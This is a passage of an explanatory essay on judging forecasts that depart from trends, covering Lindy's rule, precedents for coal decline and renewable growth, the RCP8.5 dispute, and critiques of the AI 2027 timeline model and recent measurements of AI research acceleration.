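The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published essentially the derivation above in *Nature* in 1993. He called it a Copernican principle because it assumes that we are not observing something at a special moment, just as Copernicus denied that the Earth has a special place. Gott usually stated the result as a 95 percent chance that something will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its present age. For a trend seven years old, that is between about nine weeks and 273 years. He applied the rule to Broadway plays, the Berlin Wall,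 General Motors and the human species.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that the derivation proves less than it seems to. If we pick a dog at random and don't learn its age, there is indeed a one-half chance that it is in the first half of its life. But once someone tells us that the dog is twelve, we should use what we know about how long dogs live. Let Π(t) be the chance, judged in advance, that something lasts at least t years. The chance that it lasts s more years, given that it has reached t, is then

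Π(t + s)/Π(t)

This equals t/(t + s) only if Π(t) is proportional to 1/t, so that lasting twice as long is always half as likely. The formula comes entirely from the prior belief about lifetimes and doesn't use the assumption that we are at no special moment.

To make the point, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department. For each of the six dogs over ten, he offered to bet Gott 1,000 dollars, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its current age. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of living that long, so Gott should have expected to win 3,000 dollars in total. Gott declined, saying that he did not bet and that his rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole list. All six dogs had died by the middle of 2008, well before any of them could have doubled its age.

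Dogs are an easy counterexample to Gott's rule because everyone knows how long they live. Caves accepts that the rule is the best available when we can't identify any time scale for something, and Astral Codex Ten recommends it only for cases of true ignorance. They disagree mainly about how often anyone is that ignorant. The Astral Codex Ten post reports that forecasters who study data centres think the current pace of scaling can continue for another few years. Someone who trusts that time scale has better information than the trend's age. The tenant is in a similar position if she knows that her lease runs out in 18 months.

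### The median, the mean and a constant yearly risk

Astral Codex Ten says that a process will continue "on average" for about as long as it has continued already. With the formula s/(t + s), this is true of the median but not of the mean. To find the mean remaining life, we add up the chance of still being in progress at every future moment, and the sum over the next S years is

t × ln(1 + S/t)

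Under this rule, the expected remaining life of a seven-year-old trend comes to 19 years if we stop counting after a century and 83 years if we stop after a million years. It grows without limit as we move the cutoff later, because a few very long lives contribute so much. The mean is therefore infinite, so a forecaster can't use this rule to quote an expected remaining life in years.

There is a version of the rule with a finite mean. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long detectable signs of alien technology might last, shows what it requires. If the mean remaining life is to be proportional to age, the probability density of lifetimes must fall faster than 1/T², while Gott's rule has exactly 1/T². To make the mean remaining life equal to the present age, the density has to fall as 1/T³, and the chance of ending within s years becomes

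1 − (t/(t + s))²

For AI, with t = 7 and s = 2, the chance of a break is 40 percent if "about as long again" refers to the mean, compared with 22 percent if it refers to the median.

The tenant's 10 percent a year is instead a constant risk, so a trend that has lasted thirty years is as likely to break next year as one that began last spring. The table compares the chance of a break under this assumption with the chance from the formula s/(t + s).

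| Years ahead | Lindy's rule, trend 7 years old | Lindy's rule, trend 2 years old | Constant risk of 10 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 50% | 19% |
| 5 | 42% | 71% | 41% |
| 20 | 74% | 91% | 88% |
| 50 | 88% | 96% | 99.5% |

For a trend seven years old, the two assumptions give similar chances of a break over five years, but they diverge over longer periods. With a constant risk, the trend is almost certain to break within fifty years, but under Lindy's rule it has about a one in eight chance of lasting that long.

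In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series since 1917. Caves calculates that Gott's rule gave them a 10 percent chance of winning by 2005, while assuming that every club has the same chance each year gave them 26 percent. They won in 2005. A single win is weak evidence, but the second assumption is also better justified, because most of what keeps a team from winning, such as its players and managers, changes within a few years.

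### Combining age with a base rate

Lindy's rule is compatible with a constant risk of ending if we don't know how large that risk is. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that, in this case, things with longer pasts tend to have longer futures. Suppose half of all new trends have a 30 percent risk of breaking each year and the other half have a 3 percent risk. A new trend then has a 16.5 percent chance of breaking in its first year. After seven years, 92 percent of the riskier trends have broken, compared with 19 percent of the safer ones, so a surviving trend is probably one of the safer kind. Its chance of breaking in the next year is only about 5.5 percent, even though each trend's own risk has stayed the same.

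This also makes it possible to combine the trend's age with evidence from comparable series. Let m be the average yearly risk in those series, and suppose that individual risks are spread around it in an exponential distribution, with many below the average and a few far above. The chance that a trend of age t breaks within s years is then

s/(t + s + 1/m)

Using the comparable series in effect adds 1/m years to the trend's age. If we know nothing about m and allow arbitrarily high risks, 1/m shrinks to zero and the formula becomes Lindy's rule. For the economic series, m is 2 percent a year, so 1/m is 50 years, and a seven-year-old trend has a 5/62, or 8 percent, chance of breaking within five years. For a two-year-old trend, the chance is 5/57, or 9 percent, so the disputed start date now makes little difference.

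Monthly output and interest rates may be poor comparisons for AI. If trends in comparable technologies broke once a decade on average, 1/m would be 10, and the chance would be 23 percent for the older trend and 29 percent for the younger one. The exponential distribution was also chosen for convenience, not based on measurements. The most useful thing to find would be a good estimate of how often growth rates change in young, heavily funded technologies, which could replace most of the guesswork. Neither AI Impacts' collection nor Sempere's provides one, because both were compiled mainly to find jumps.

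### From any break to the required one

So far, a break has meant any lasting change in the trend, but a scenario needs a particular one. Suppose a scenario has AI progress speeding up sharply within five years. Lindy's rule with the 2019 date gives a 42 percent chance that the trend breaks at all in that period. If half of all breaks are upward, and a third of the upward ones are large enough and come early enough, the scenario's chance of coming true through a break is

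0.42 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.07

The half and the third are only illustrative. Someone with no information about the direction would assume a half, but that would be wrong for a trend close to a physical limit. The count of technological discontinuities can't provide a better estimate, because the researchers looked only for progress that came faster than expected.

For the last factor, the timing of the break matters as much as its size. To reach the neighbour's 1,500 euros, the rent must rise by 8.4 percent a year if the break comes immediately, by 12.2 percent in each of the remaining three years if it comes after two more years on trend, and by 33 percent in the last year if it comes after four. A late break must therefore be much larger to have the same effect, and large breaks are presumably rarer than small ones. By Lindy's rule, if a seven-year-old trend breaks within five years, the chance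 that it does so in the first two is only about 53 percent.

The scenario's 7 percent chance also depends on the chance of any break. Using the 8 percent from the economic series lowers it to a little over 1 percent, and using the 71 percent from the 2024 date raises it to 12 percent. Even if a break were certain, the scenario's chance would be only 17 percent.

A scenario in which AI progress soon stalls requires a downward break, and it also has a 7 percent chance using the same factors. The rest of the 42 percent covers breaks that are too small or too late for either scenario. The trend has a 58 percent chance of continuing for the full five years if it began in 2019, but only a 29 percent chance if it began in 2024.

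## Comparing the required change with the fastest on record

The last calculation used a guess that a third of upward breaks would be large and early enough for the scenario. A forecaster can replace part of that guess with evidence by looking up the fastest change on record in comparable cases. The neighbour's scenario needs the rent to rise by 8.4 percent a year for five years. Suppose the tenant looks up other streets that got a metro station. If rents on one of them rose by 12 percent a year for five years, a rise as fast as the neighbour's has happened before, though the scenario may still be unlikely. If the fastest rise was 5 percent a year, the neighbour has to explain why the rent would rise faster on this street than on any of the others.

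The test uses the fastest cases because a scenario that departs from a trend is already expected to be unusual, so showing that it exceeds the average rate of change adds little. The periods compared must be the same length, since a record year is nearly always faster than a record decade. The measure must also adjust for the size of the system, or the largest systems will hold all the records.

### Past declines in coal, oil and gas

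Scenarios that limit global warming to 1.5°C have power companies giving up coal, and in many cases gas, within a few decades. Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline*, looked for anything comparable in the past. They searched the records of 105 countries, five world regions and the world as a whole for ten-year periods between 1960 and 2018 in which electricity from a fossil fuel declined. They measured each decline against the whole electricity system:

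D = (S₁ − S₀) / ((T₀ + T₁) / 2)

Here S₀ and S₁ are the electricity generated from the fuel at the start and end of the decade, and T₀ and T₁ are the total supply. If a fuel provides 5 percent of a country's electricity and its output halves while total supply stays the same, D is −2.5 percent. The researchers used three-year averages to smooth out unusual years and left out 97 declines in which the fuel regained its old level within ten years. For the comparison with scenarios, they kept 43 declines of at least 5 percent, all in systems larger than 100 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, roughly the size of Norway's.

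The larger the system, the slower its fastest decline has been. Ten of the 11 cases above 30 percent occurred in countries that generate less than 50 TWh a year. Between 100 and 1,000 TWh, the record is the 30 percent fall in British coal power from 2007 to 2017, and almost every other decline was below 25 percent. Above 1,000 TWh, declines rarely exceeded 10 percent, although American coal fell by 19 percent of supply from 2008 to 2018. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries with a combined system of nearly 10,000 TWh, coal fell by 11 percent over the same years. Worldwide, the only notable case is oil, which lost 5 percent between 1977 and 1987.

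Averaging explains part of this pattern. A region's decline is the average of its members' declines, weighted by size, so the region can decline as fast as its fastest member only if all the others do so in the same decade. Vinichenko and colleagues also tested whether small systems hold the records merely because there are more of them, and concluded that this was not the whole explanation. However, they divided the sample at 100, 200 and 300 TWh. The regions in the scenarios use 1,600 TWh or more, and only a handful of past cases are that large.

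### One scenario in three units

Asian coal declines fastest in these scenarios. In those with little or no overshoot of 1.5°C, its median fall between 2020 and 2030 equals 31 percent of a system averaging about 12,000 TWh. The table compares this with two precedents.

| Fall in coal power over ten years | Britain, 2007–2017 | OECD, 2008–2018 | Asia, 2020–2030, median scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
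| In TWh a year | about 110 | about 1,100 | about 3,700 |
| As a percentage of coal power at the start | about 80% | about 33% | about 60% |
| As a percentage of total electricity supply | 30% | 11% | 31% |

The bottom row and the OECD's 33 percent are published figures. The top row is the bottom row multiplied by the size of each system, which for Britain was a little under 400 TWh. The other two percentages in the middle row are calculated from assumed starting shares for coal of about 35 percent of supply in Britain and 60 percent in Asia.

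How the scenario's decline in coal power compares with past declines depends on the unit. In terawatt-hours, it is more than three times as fast as the OECD's and over thirty times as fast as Britain's. Relative to the starting level of coal power, it is slower than Britain's. As a share of supply, it roughly equals the British record but is nearly three times as fast as the OECD's decline, which is the only precedent of similar size.

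The best unit for the comparison depends on what limits the change. If the limit is the world's capacity to make some component, such as turbines or transformers, the absolute amount matters. Percentage growth suits a young technology whose sales pay for the next factory, but it makes scenarios that start from almost nothing look more feasible than they are. For closing coal plants, the main difficulty is replacing their electricity, and a larger economy has more builders and money to do that. Share of supply is therefore the better unit, provided the analyst also looks for precedents of similar size.

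Researchers have disagreed partly because they measured growth in different units. *The feasibility of climate action* (Jewell and Cherp, 2023) reviews studies that compared past energy transitions with climate scenarios. Kramer and Haigh measured the growth of energy sources in absolute units and supported the view that the scenarios involve faster growth than past transitions. Wilson and colleagues, who measured each technology's growth relative to the size of the energy system, rejected that view, as did Loftus and colleagues, who adjusted for the size of the economy. The studies also covered different technologies, so the choice of unit may not explain the whole disagreement.

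### The conditions behind the precedents

A past case also had causes and circumstances that the scenario may lack. Jewell and Cherp therefore propose a *feasibility space*, a chart that plots past cases and the scenario by both the speed of change and the conditions under which it occurs. They present it as a bridge between two ways of forecasting described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. With the *inside view*, forecasters study the plan and the obstacles to it, while with the *outside view*, they ignore those details and look at what happened in similar cases. Jewell and Cherp want the outside view as a check because adding detail to the inside view can make people more confident in a plan without making the plan more realistic.

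To build such a chart, the analyst first states what the scenario requires, where and by when, and then collects past cases with similar causes. The chart that Vinichenko and colleagues made for fossil fuels plots the ten-year decline against the change in electricity demand. Demand matters because new power plants must cover its growth as well as replace the lost coal. OECD demand grew by only 1 percent while coal fell by 11 percent, so other sources had to grow by about 12 percent of supply. In the median Asian scenario, demand grows by 27 percent while coal falls by 31 percent, so other sources must grow by about 58 percent of supply. By this measure, the scenario requires nearly five times as much change as occurred in the OECD, compared with less than three times when only coal is counted.

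The researchers divided the chart into squares and counted the past cases in each, giving more weight to larger systems. They assumed that each case is also evidence for anything easier, meaning a slower decline or slower growth in demand. This produced four zones. Zone A has many precedents, Zone B has only a few, and Zone C has none. All but one of the precedents in Zone B replaced the fuel with another fossil fuel or with nuclear power. Zone D contains steep declines in the former Soviet Union after its economy collapsed. Some of these were fast enough, but they aren't precedents for a scenario in which economies keep growing.

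Of 69 scenarios for OECD coal, 33 fell in Zone A, 33 in Zone B and two in Zone C. For Asian coal, 23 of the 35 scenarios with little or no overshoot had no precedent. Six more had only rare precedents, and the last six looked easier until 2030 but then needed a faster decline. Even among the Asian scenarios with more overshoot, most required a rare or unprecedented change at some point before 2040. The zones show how much evidence there is and are not probabilities, since a scenario in Zone A may be one that no government intends to follow.

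The age of Asia's coal plants also makes its task harder than the chart suggests. OECD plants were on average 31 years old when the OECD's decline began, while Asia's were 12 years old in 2020, and owners of young plants have more to lose by closing them. The scenarios compared less favorably with past declines when the researchers used twenty-year periods, because many past declines came before or after years of growth, whereas the declines in the scenarios continue.

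### The growth of wind and solar power

Coal power can disappear only as fast as something replaces it, unless demand falls. Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021), in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, therefore looked for the fastest growth that countries had achieved with the main replacements. They fitted sigmoids to national records and picked out the countries where growth had stopped accelerating. On the simplest sigmoid, growth peaks at the inflection point, where the technology adds

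L × k / 4

each year. L is the ceiling and k sets how quickly the country moves along the curve. The researchers expressed this peak as a share of total electricity supply, so that Denmark and India could appear on the same scale.

For onshore wind, peak growth was typically 0.8 percent of supply a year, and half of the countries lay between 0.6 and 1.1 percent. At 0.8 percent a year, wind adds 8 percent of supply in a decade, about a seventh of what the median Asian scenario needs from all replacements together. In some scenarios, solar power adds more than 3.3 percent of global supply every year. In Informed Infrastructure's *Expansion of wind and solar power too slow to stop climate change*, Cherp notes that Germany was the only larger country to sustain onshore wind growth comparable with the median climate scenario. That scenario would require the world as a whole to build at Germany's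 pace.

Defenders of fast scenarios often expect latecomers to do better because they can buy cheap equipment that others have improved. Cherp and colleagues found that latecomers moved through the stages of adoption faster but had not reached higher peak growth rates. If both findings hold on the simple curve, k has risen while the peak rate, L × k / 4, has not, so the ceiling L must be lower for latecomers. Lower ceilings would be a serious problem for the scenarios, but this inference relies on fitted curves. As with Ge and colleagues' sigmoid for AI time horizons, a curve that seems to have passed its steepest point may turn upward again, so a national peak measured in 2021 is only the highest rate so far.

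### The dispute over RCP8.5

RCP8.5, a scenario used in climate models, is at the other extreme. It assumes that people burn so much fossil fuel that the extra heating reaches 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. Many researchers treated it as "business as usual", the future to expect without further climate policy. In 2020 the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this was misleading, partly because the scenario requires about a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. According to *Scientific American*, they were concerned that presenting it as a plausible default could be counterproductive for policy.

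RCP8.5 easily passes the speed test. A fivefold increase over eighty years is 2 percent a year. In the scenario's successor, SSP5-8.5, carbon dioxide emissions roughly triple between 2020 and 2100, or 1.4 percent a year, whereas fossil emissions rose about sevenfold between 1940 and 2020, or 2.5 percent a year. In absolute terms, however, annual emissions in the scenario rise by about a billion tonnes a year on average, somewhat more than they rose in the 2000s. The historical precedent shows that the scenario's pace is possible but gives no reason to expect it now. The case against the scenario is that growth would have to resume and continue for decades when, as Hausfather told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), global emissions have flattened in recent years.

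Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) made the best-known defence of RCP8.5 in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1 percent of the scenario's, and argued that RCP8.5 was also the best match up to 2050 under existing and announced policies. Their institute's press release, *'Worst-case' CO2 emissions scenario is best for assessing climate risk and impacts* (2020), quotes their conclusion that if RCP8.5 did not exist, "we'd have to create it". They defended it mainly for decisions about the next few decades, for which they thought the scenario's later decades mattered less.

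Cumulative totals are a reasonable choice for that purpose, because warming depends largely on how much carbon dioxide has built up, but they are a poor way to detect a change in trend. If one path grows by 2 percent a year for fifteen years, and another does the same for ten years and then stops growing, their totals differ by only about 2 percent. The close match also came from two offsetting errors in RCP8.5, whose fossil emissions were too high and land-use emissions too low. Two newer scenarios with moderate emissions fit the same totals better than SSP5-8.5 does.

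In 2021, Matthew Burgess and colleagues attributed the gap between actual emissions and the scenarios largely to incomes per head, which had grown more slowly than the scenarios assumed. Their finding is relevant to a later disagreement about why RCP8.5 became implausible. King (2026), in *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*, credits action on climate change, while the blog post *How different are RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 climate change impacts?* says that naming policy as the main reason is revisionist history. RCP8.5 may have been a fair worst case when researchers designed it if policy and cheap renewables later made it implausible. But if incomes were the main reason, its emissions were too high from the start.

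*High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* estimates the chance that emissions in 2100 will exceed those in SSP5-8.5, using probabilistic projections from the research institute Resources for the Future. It puts that chance well below 1 percent, and the projections' 95th percentile is 53 billion tonnes below the scenario's emissions. The result depends on those projections, but it separates whether the world could follow such a path from whether it probably will, two questions that the phrase "business as usual" conflated.

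The newest scenario set for climate models drops the old high case, as Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, quotes that paper as calling the SSP5-8.5 emission levels "implausible", partly because of trends in the cost of renewables. The new high case has lower emissions, but according to IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 because the climate's response is uncertain. The new lowest scenario no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C. Van Vuuren told E&E News that the best path his team could think of first reaches about 1.7 or 1.8°C and then falls. The modellers revised both ends of the range in response to what had happened since the previous set.

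A scenario dropped from a set of plausible futures can still be useful for other purposes. Robert Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, has defended RCP8.5 as a way to see how climate models behave in a world 5°C warmer. Similarly, an engineer may increase the load on a simulated bridge until it fails, without expecting traffic that heavy.

### When nobody has tried before

The main objection to judging scenarios by past records is that the records contain only what people attempted. Governments in the 1970s gave up oil because they feared for their supplies, and until recently hardly any government tried to close coal plants for the sake of the climate. Declines may therefore have been no faster because governments didn't try harder, and the record can't show whether a scenario that assumes much greater effort is feasible.

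The record gives this objection some support. In 2007, no recorded decline in a power system as large as Britain's had been much faster than 25 percent of supply in ten years. A scenario in which British coal power fell by 30 percent of supply in ten years would therefore have failed the test as unprecedented, but a decline of that size then took place. American coal power set a similar record among the largest systems soon afterwards.

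How often should records fall? If there have been n comparable cases and k more are coming, and all of them result from the same process in random order, the chance that the fastest of all is among the new ones is

k / (n + k)

With 43 past cases, the next one has a 1/44 chance, or about 2 percent, of setting a record. The chance that at least one of the next ten does is 10/53, or 19 percent. A record somewhere is therefore much more likely than a record in a place named in advance. The chance is also higher when fewer past cases are comparable. If the analyst accepts only five past declines as similar to Asia's, the next has a one in six chance of beating them all, so the lack of a precedent is weak evidence against the scenario. But these are the chances of a new record of any size, and the median Asian scenario needs one nearly three times the OECD's.

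The formula also assumes that future attempts will resemble past ones, and the objection is that they will not. National pledges are one way to check, since they indicate how hard governments intend to try. Vinichenko and colleagues included pledges to phase out coal, such as Germany's, which amounts to a decline of 24 percent of supply per decade. At least up to 2021, none of the pledges they examined went beyond what countries of similar size had already done.

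Another way is to look in other fields for cases where people did try as hard as they could. Jewell and Cherp mention a study of the European Union's hydrogen targets that used nuclear weapons and high-speed railways among its comparisons. This reduces the risk of mistaking low effort for a limit on how fast change can happen, but it also weakens the analogy, because a government that builds a few expensive weapons does not have to persuade millions of customers to buy them.

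Jewell and Cherp accept that the future will differ from the past, but point out that the forces expected to speed up energy transitions have been at work before. Governments backed earlier transitions, costs fell, and poorer countries adopted advanced technology, but vested interests, physical limits and weak institutions slowed those transitions. Anyone who expects an unprecedented rate has to explain why the combined effect of these forces will be different this time. Naming a helpful force that was also present in the slower transitions doesn't explain the difference.

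Requiring an explanation doesn't rule out fast scenarios, because sometimes there is one. Britain began weakening its coal industry in the 1980s and had its record decline about thirty years later, when its coal plants were 35 years old on average and electricity demand was falling. An observer who knew this had reason to expect an unusually fast decline before it showed in the figures. The same explanation did not apply to Asia in 2020, where plants were much younger and electricity demand was growing rapidly.

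## Testing the cause given for the break

In 2007, the age of Britain's coal plants gave anyone who knew it a reason to expect a break from the trend, and they could not have found that reason in the record of past declines. A causal case for a break should cover what has kept the trend going, what will change, when and by how much, and what people should see beforehand if the explanation is right.

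The neighbour who predicts a rent of 1,500 euros has so far supplied only the second, the metro station. Suppose the rent has risen by 3 percent a year because a city rule forbids larger increases. The station will make the flat more attractive, but the landlord still can't raise the rent any faster, so her scenario fails. If the landlord was free to raise it faster but held back to keep a reliable tenant, the station might change his mind. The neighbour would then need an opening date well within the five years, rents from other streets that got a station, and an early sign, such as new tenants nearby already paying more. The tenant can check most of this long before the five years are up.

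### When the old behaviour depended on the old rules

The economist Robert Lucas criticized his own profession on similar grounds in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Governments were using statistical models of past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that the patterns in the data partly reflected how people had responded to the old policies, so a new policy could change the patterns. For example, years of high inflation had often been years of low unemployment. But if a government tries to keep unemployment low by allowing permanent inflation, workers and firms come to expect higher prices and build them into wages, and the gain in jobs disappears.

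This argument, known as the Lucas critique, can justify setting aside even a long record. If the city abolishes its cap on rent increases, ten years of bills show only how the landlord behaved under the cap. But the critique doesn't predict what he will do next, and a defender who cites it still has to name the rule or habit that is changing. It may also matter less often than economists assume. Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the papers that cite Lucas and reported in 1995 that almost none of them showed the effect in real data.

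### Causal forces and the rule of conservatism

Knowing only which way causes push a series can improve a forecast. In *Causal Forces* (1993), J. Scott Armstrong and Fred Collopy sorted causes into five kinds. Growth forces push a series up whatever it has been doing, and decay forces push it down. Supporting forces reinforce its recent direction, opposing forces work against it, and regressing forces pull the series back towards a normal level. Armstrong and Collopy's main rule was not to extend a trend that runs against the forces acting on the series.

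They tested the rule on 20 annual series with such contrary trends. For forecasts one year ahead, predicting no further change gave a median error 18 percent smaller than extending the trend. For forecasts six years ahead, the error was 40 percent smaller. On four other data sets, the reductions were 17 and 43 percent. The rule shows when to stop trusting a trend, but a forecaster who follows it predicts no change, which is far more modest than most scenarios. It also gives no reason to abandon the trend in AI progress, since growth in investment and in the number of researchers favors its continuation.

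Armstrong, Kesten Green and Andreas Graefe later proposed a broader principle in *Golden Rule of Forecasting: Be Conservative* (2015). They call a forecast conservative if it is consistent with everything known about the past and present, and they derive 28 guidelines from this. Of the 105 papers they found with relevant comparisons, 102 supported the guidelines, and ignoring a single guideline raised forecast error by more than 40% on average. They were reviewing evidence for their own guidelines, but the result gives some support for asking a scenario's author to justify a departure from a trend.

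A forecast that is conservative in this sense still includes a change when the causes of that change are well understood, but people can disagree about which causes are understood. In 2009 Green and Armstrong, with the astrophysicist Willie Soon, proposed a forecast of no change in global temperature as a benchmark for climate policy. They doubted that climate models justified departing from it. But the warming effect of carbon dioxide was well-established physics, and the world has since warmed by several tenths of a degree. The rule can't settle a dispute about a cause, because the forecaster has to judge the cause before applying the rule.

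### The curve behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent before the end of 2027. They presented it as a plausible course of events and published a quantitative model with it. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the physicist and blogger titotal examined the part of the model that forecasts the *superhuman coder*, an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

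One version of the model extends METR's time horizons at 80 percent reliability. The forecasters gave about 40 percent of the probability to an exponential curve and about 40 percent to a superexponential one, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, then n doublings take

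T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and r is 0.9. Ten doublings then take 26 months, compared with 40 at a steady pace. As n grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even infinitely many doublings take only 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, the same time the steady trend takes to complete ten.

The model's central values were a starting horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months, so the horizon would become infinite after 45 months. Of its two main forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of work as the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and Lifland chose 10 years. The table shows how long it takes to reach each threshold before the model's other adjustments, counting 167 working hours in a month and 2,000 in a year.

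| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | about 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | – | never | 45 months |

The forecasters' disagreement makes a difference of 28 months on the steady curve but only eight on the superexponential curve, because the last doublings there take almost no time. An early date therefore depends mostly on the assumption that doublings keep getting shorter, so that assumption needs the strongest causal support.

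### titotal's objections and the authors' replies

titotal found little support for it. The forecasters gave no reason for choosing 10 percent, and originally attached no uncertainty to it. With the same first doubling, the curve would reach infinity after 90 months if each doubling took 5 percent less time, and after less than two years if each took 20 percent less. The starting horizon, by contrast, hardly matters to when the curve reaches infinity. A Reddit user lowered it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulations still most often put the superhuman coder in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

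titotal concedes that an approximation may be useful for a few years even if it later gives absurd values. The model also switches to another method once it reaches the required horizon. Still, the arguments for this curve were weak. One was that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubts that this holds for AI, because the internet has far more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones. Nobody had measured whether it does, and Nguyen and Fithian's analysis showed that METR's tasks can't be used to measure how difficulty grows beyond their range.

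Another argument was that companies now release their models sooner after training them. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after its initial training ended, and Grok 3 after one month. But if the delay has shrunk, the models' completion dates are further apart than their release dates, so progress has been slower than the chart suggests. Lifland agreed to remove this argument.

The model accounts for the best-known reason for acceleration, AI's help with AI research, in a separate step that applies a research speedup to every curve. Even the curve labeled exponential therefore grows faster than exponentially. titotal applied this step to past years and found that it implied AI progress was about 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 percent. The equation's failure on the recent past is a serious objection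 because the same equation determines the future speedup.

The forecasters replied that they preferred their second model, which starts from a test of AI research skills called RE-Bench. titotal found that they had themselves chosen the date at which AI would master the test, and that the simulation never used the curve they showed fitted to its scores. Lifland answered that the curve had informed their choice and agreed to make this clear. He also agreed that a widely shared chart of the scenario's time horizons did not show the model's results. A revision in June 2025 added uncertainty to the 10 percent figure and replaced the speedup calculation with a more complicated one, though titotal thought most of the objections still applied. The group published a new model with later dates in December 2025, and moved its dates forward again in April 2026.

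These objections weaken the calculation more than the scenario. Even if the argument for 2027 is bad, AI research could still accelerate, but readers can't use the model's output as independent evidence for the date.

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It found progress on the quantitative measures running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative predictions on schedule. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, it would arrive after about 35 months, in early 2028. The grading is little help in judging the disputed curve, however. With the model's central values, the first two doublings take 8.6 months on the superexponential curve and 9 months on the steady one, so results from 2025 couldn't have distinguished them. Judging the acceleration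 this early requires looking at its proposed cause.

### How strong the feedback has to be

The proposed cause is that better AI systems help researchers build still better ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this feedback would keep AI progress accelerating with no growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. They call this a *self-sustaining acceleration*. Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a system of a given capability.

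Suppose efficiency rises by 1 percent, and let E be the resulting percentage change in the rate at which researchers add new improvements. In the basic model,

E = a + b × c

Here a is the direct effect of past improvements on the search for new ones, which is usually well below 1 because the easy discoveries come first. The feedback from AI is b × c, where c is how much an increase in efficiency raises AI capability and b is how much an increase in capability speeds up the search. Progress accelerates by itself only if E is greater than 1.

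AI can help a great deal with its own improvement without setting off an explosion. Suppose a is 0.4 and b × c is 0.5, both invented figures, so that E is 0.9. When efficiency doubles, improvements arrive 2⁰·⁹, or 1.87, times as fast, but they add to a stock twice as large, so the percentage growth rate falls by 7 percent. If b × c were 0.7, E would be 1.1 and the growth rate would rise by 7 percent.

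Cunningham and colleagues measure the feedback with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They calculate that for the acceleration of AI progress to sustain itself, each additional point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, but that it has been getting stronger and could cross the threshold soon.

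Both figures are uncertain. The 9 percent comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and the index's units depend on how its makers constructed it. The calculation also needs data that companies don't publish, such as how much they spend running AI systems for research.

The feedback can also be strong for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two parts that each use 50 units of computing, where AI helps to improve only one. If that part needed a tenth of the computing, the total would fall from 100 units to 55, and if it needed none, the total would still be 50. The company would see a burst of progress that soon ran out. Experiments may be a similar constraint, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, however quickly AI produces them. In 2024 about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing went on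 work other than final training runs, according to an estimate the paper cites. Attempts to measure how far researchers can make up for a shortage of computing for experiments have been inconclusive.

Faster progress doesn't show that the threshold has been crossed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the threshold as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects. Above 1, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. Its model implies that the number can rise above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and that progress can be rapid while the number is below 1.

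The builders of the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, faced a threshold of this kind, above which a chain reaction would grow on its own instead of dying out. Enrico Fermi's team measured the neutrons as they added each layer of uranium and graphite, and predicted which layer would take the reactor over the threshold. A scenario's author can't yet make such a precise prediction about AI, but can likewise use measurements of the feedback's strength from before the break.

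### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which thezvi quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers studied internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

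This is evidence of an acceleration, but the estimated size depends on the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports an estimate that ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. The figure may be lower with those models because Anthropic was catching up with competitors, which would speed up the company more than the field.

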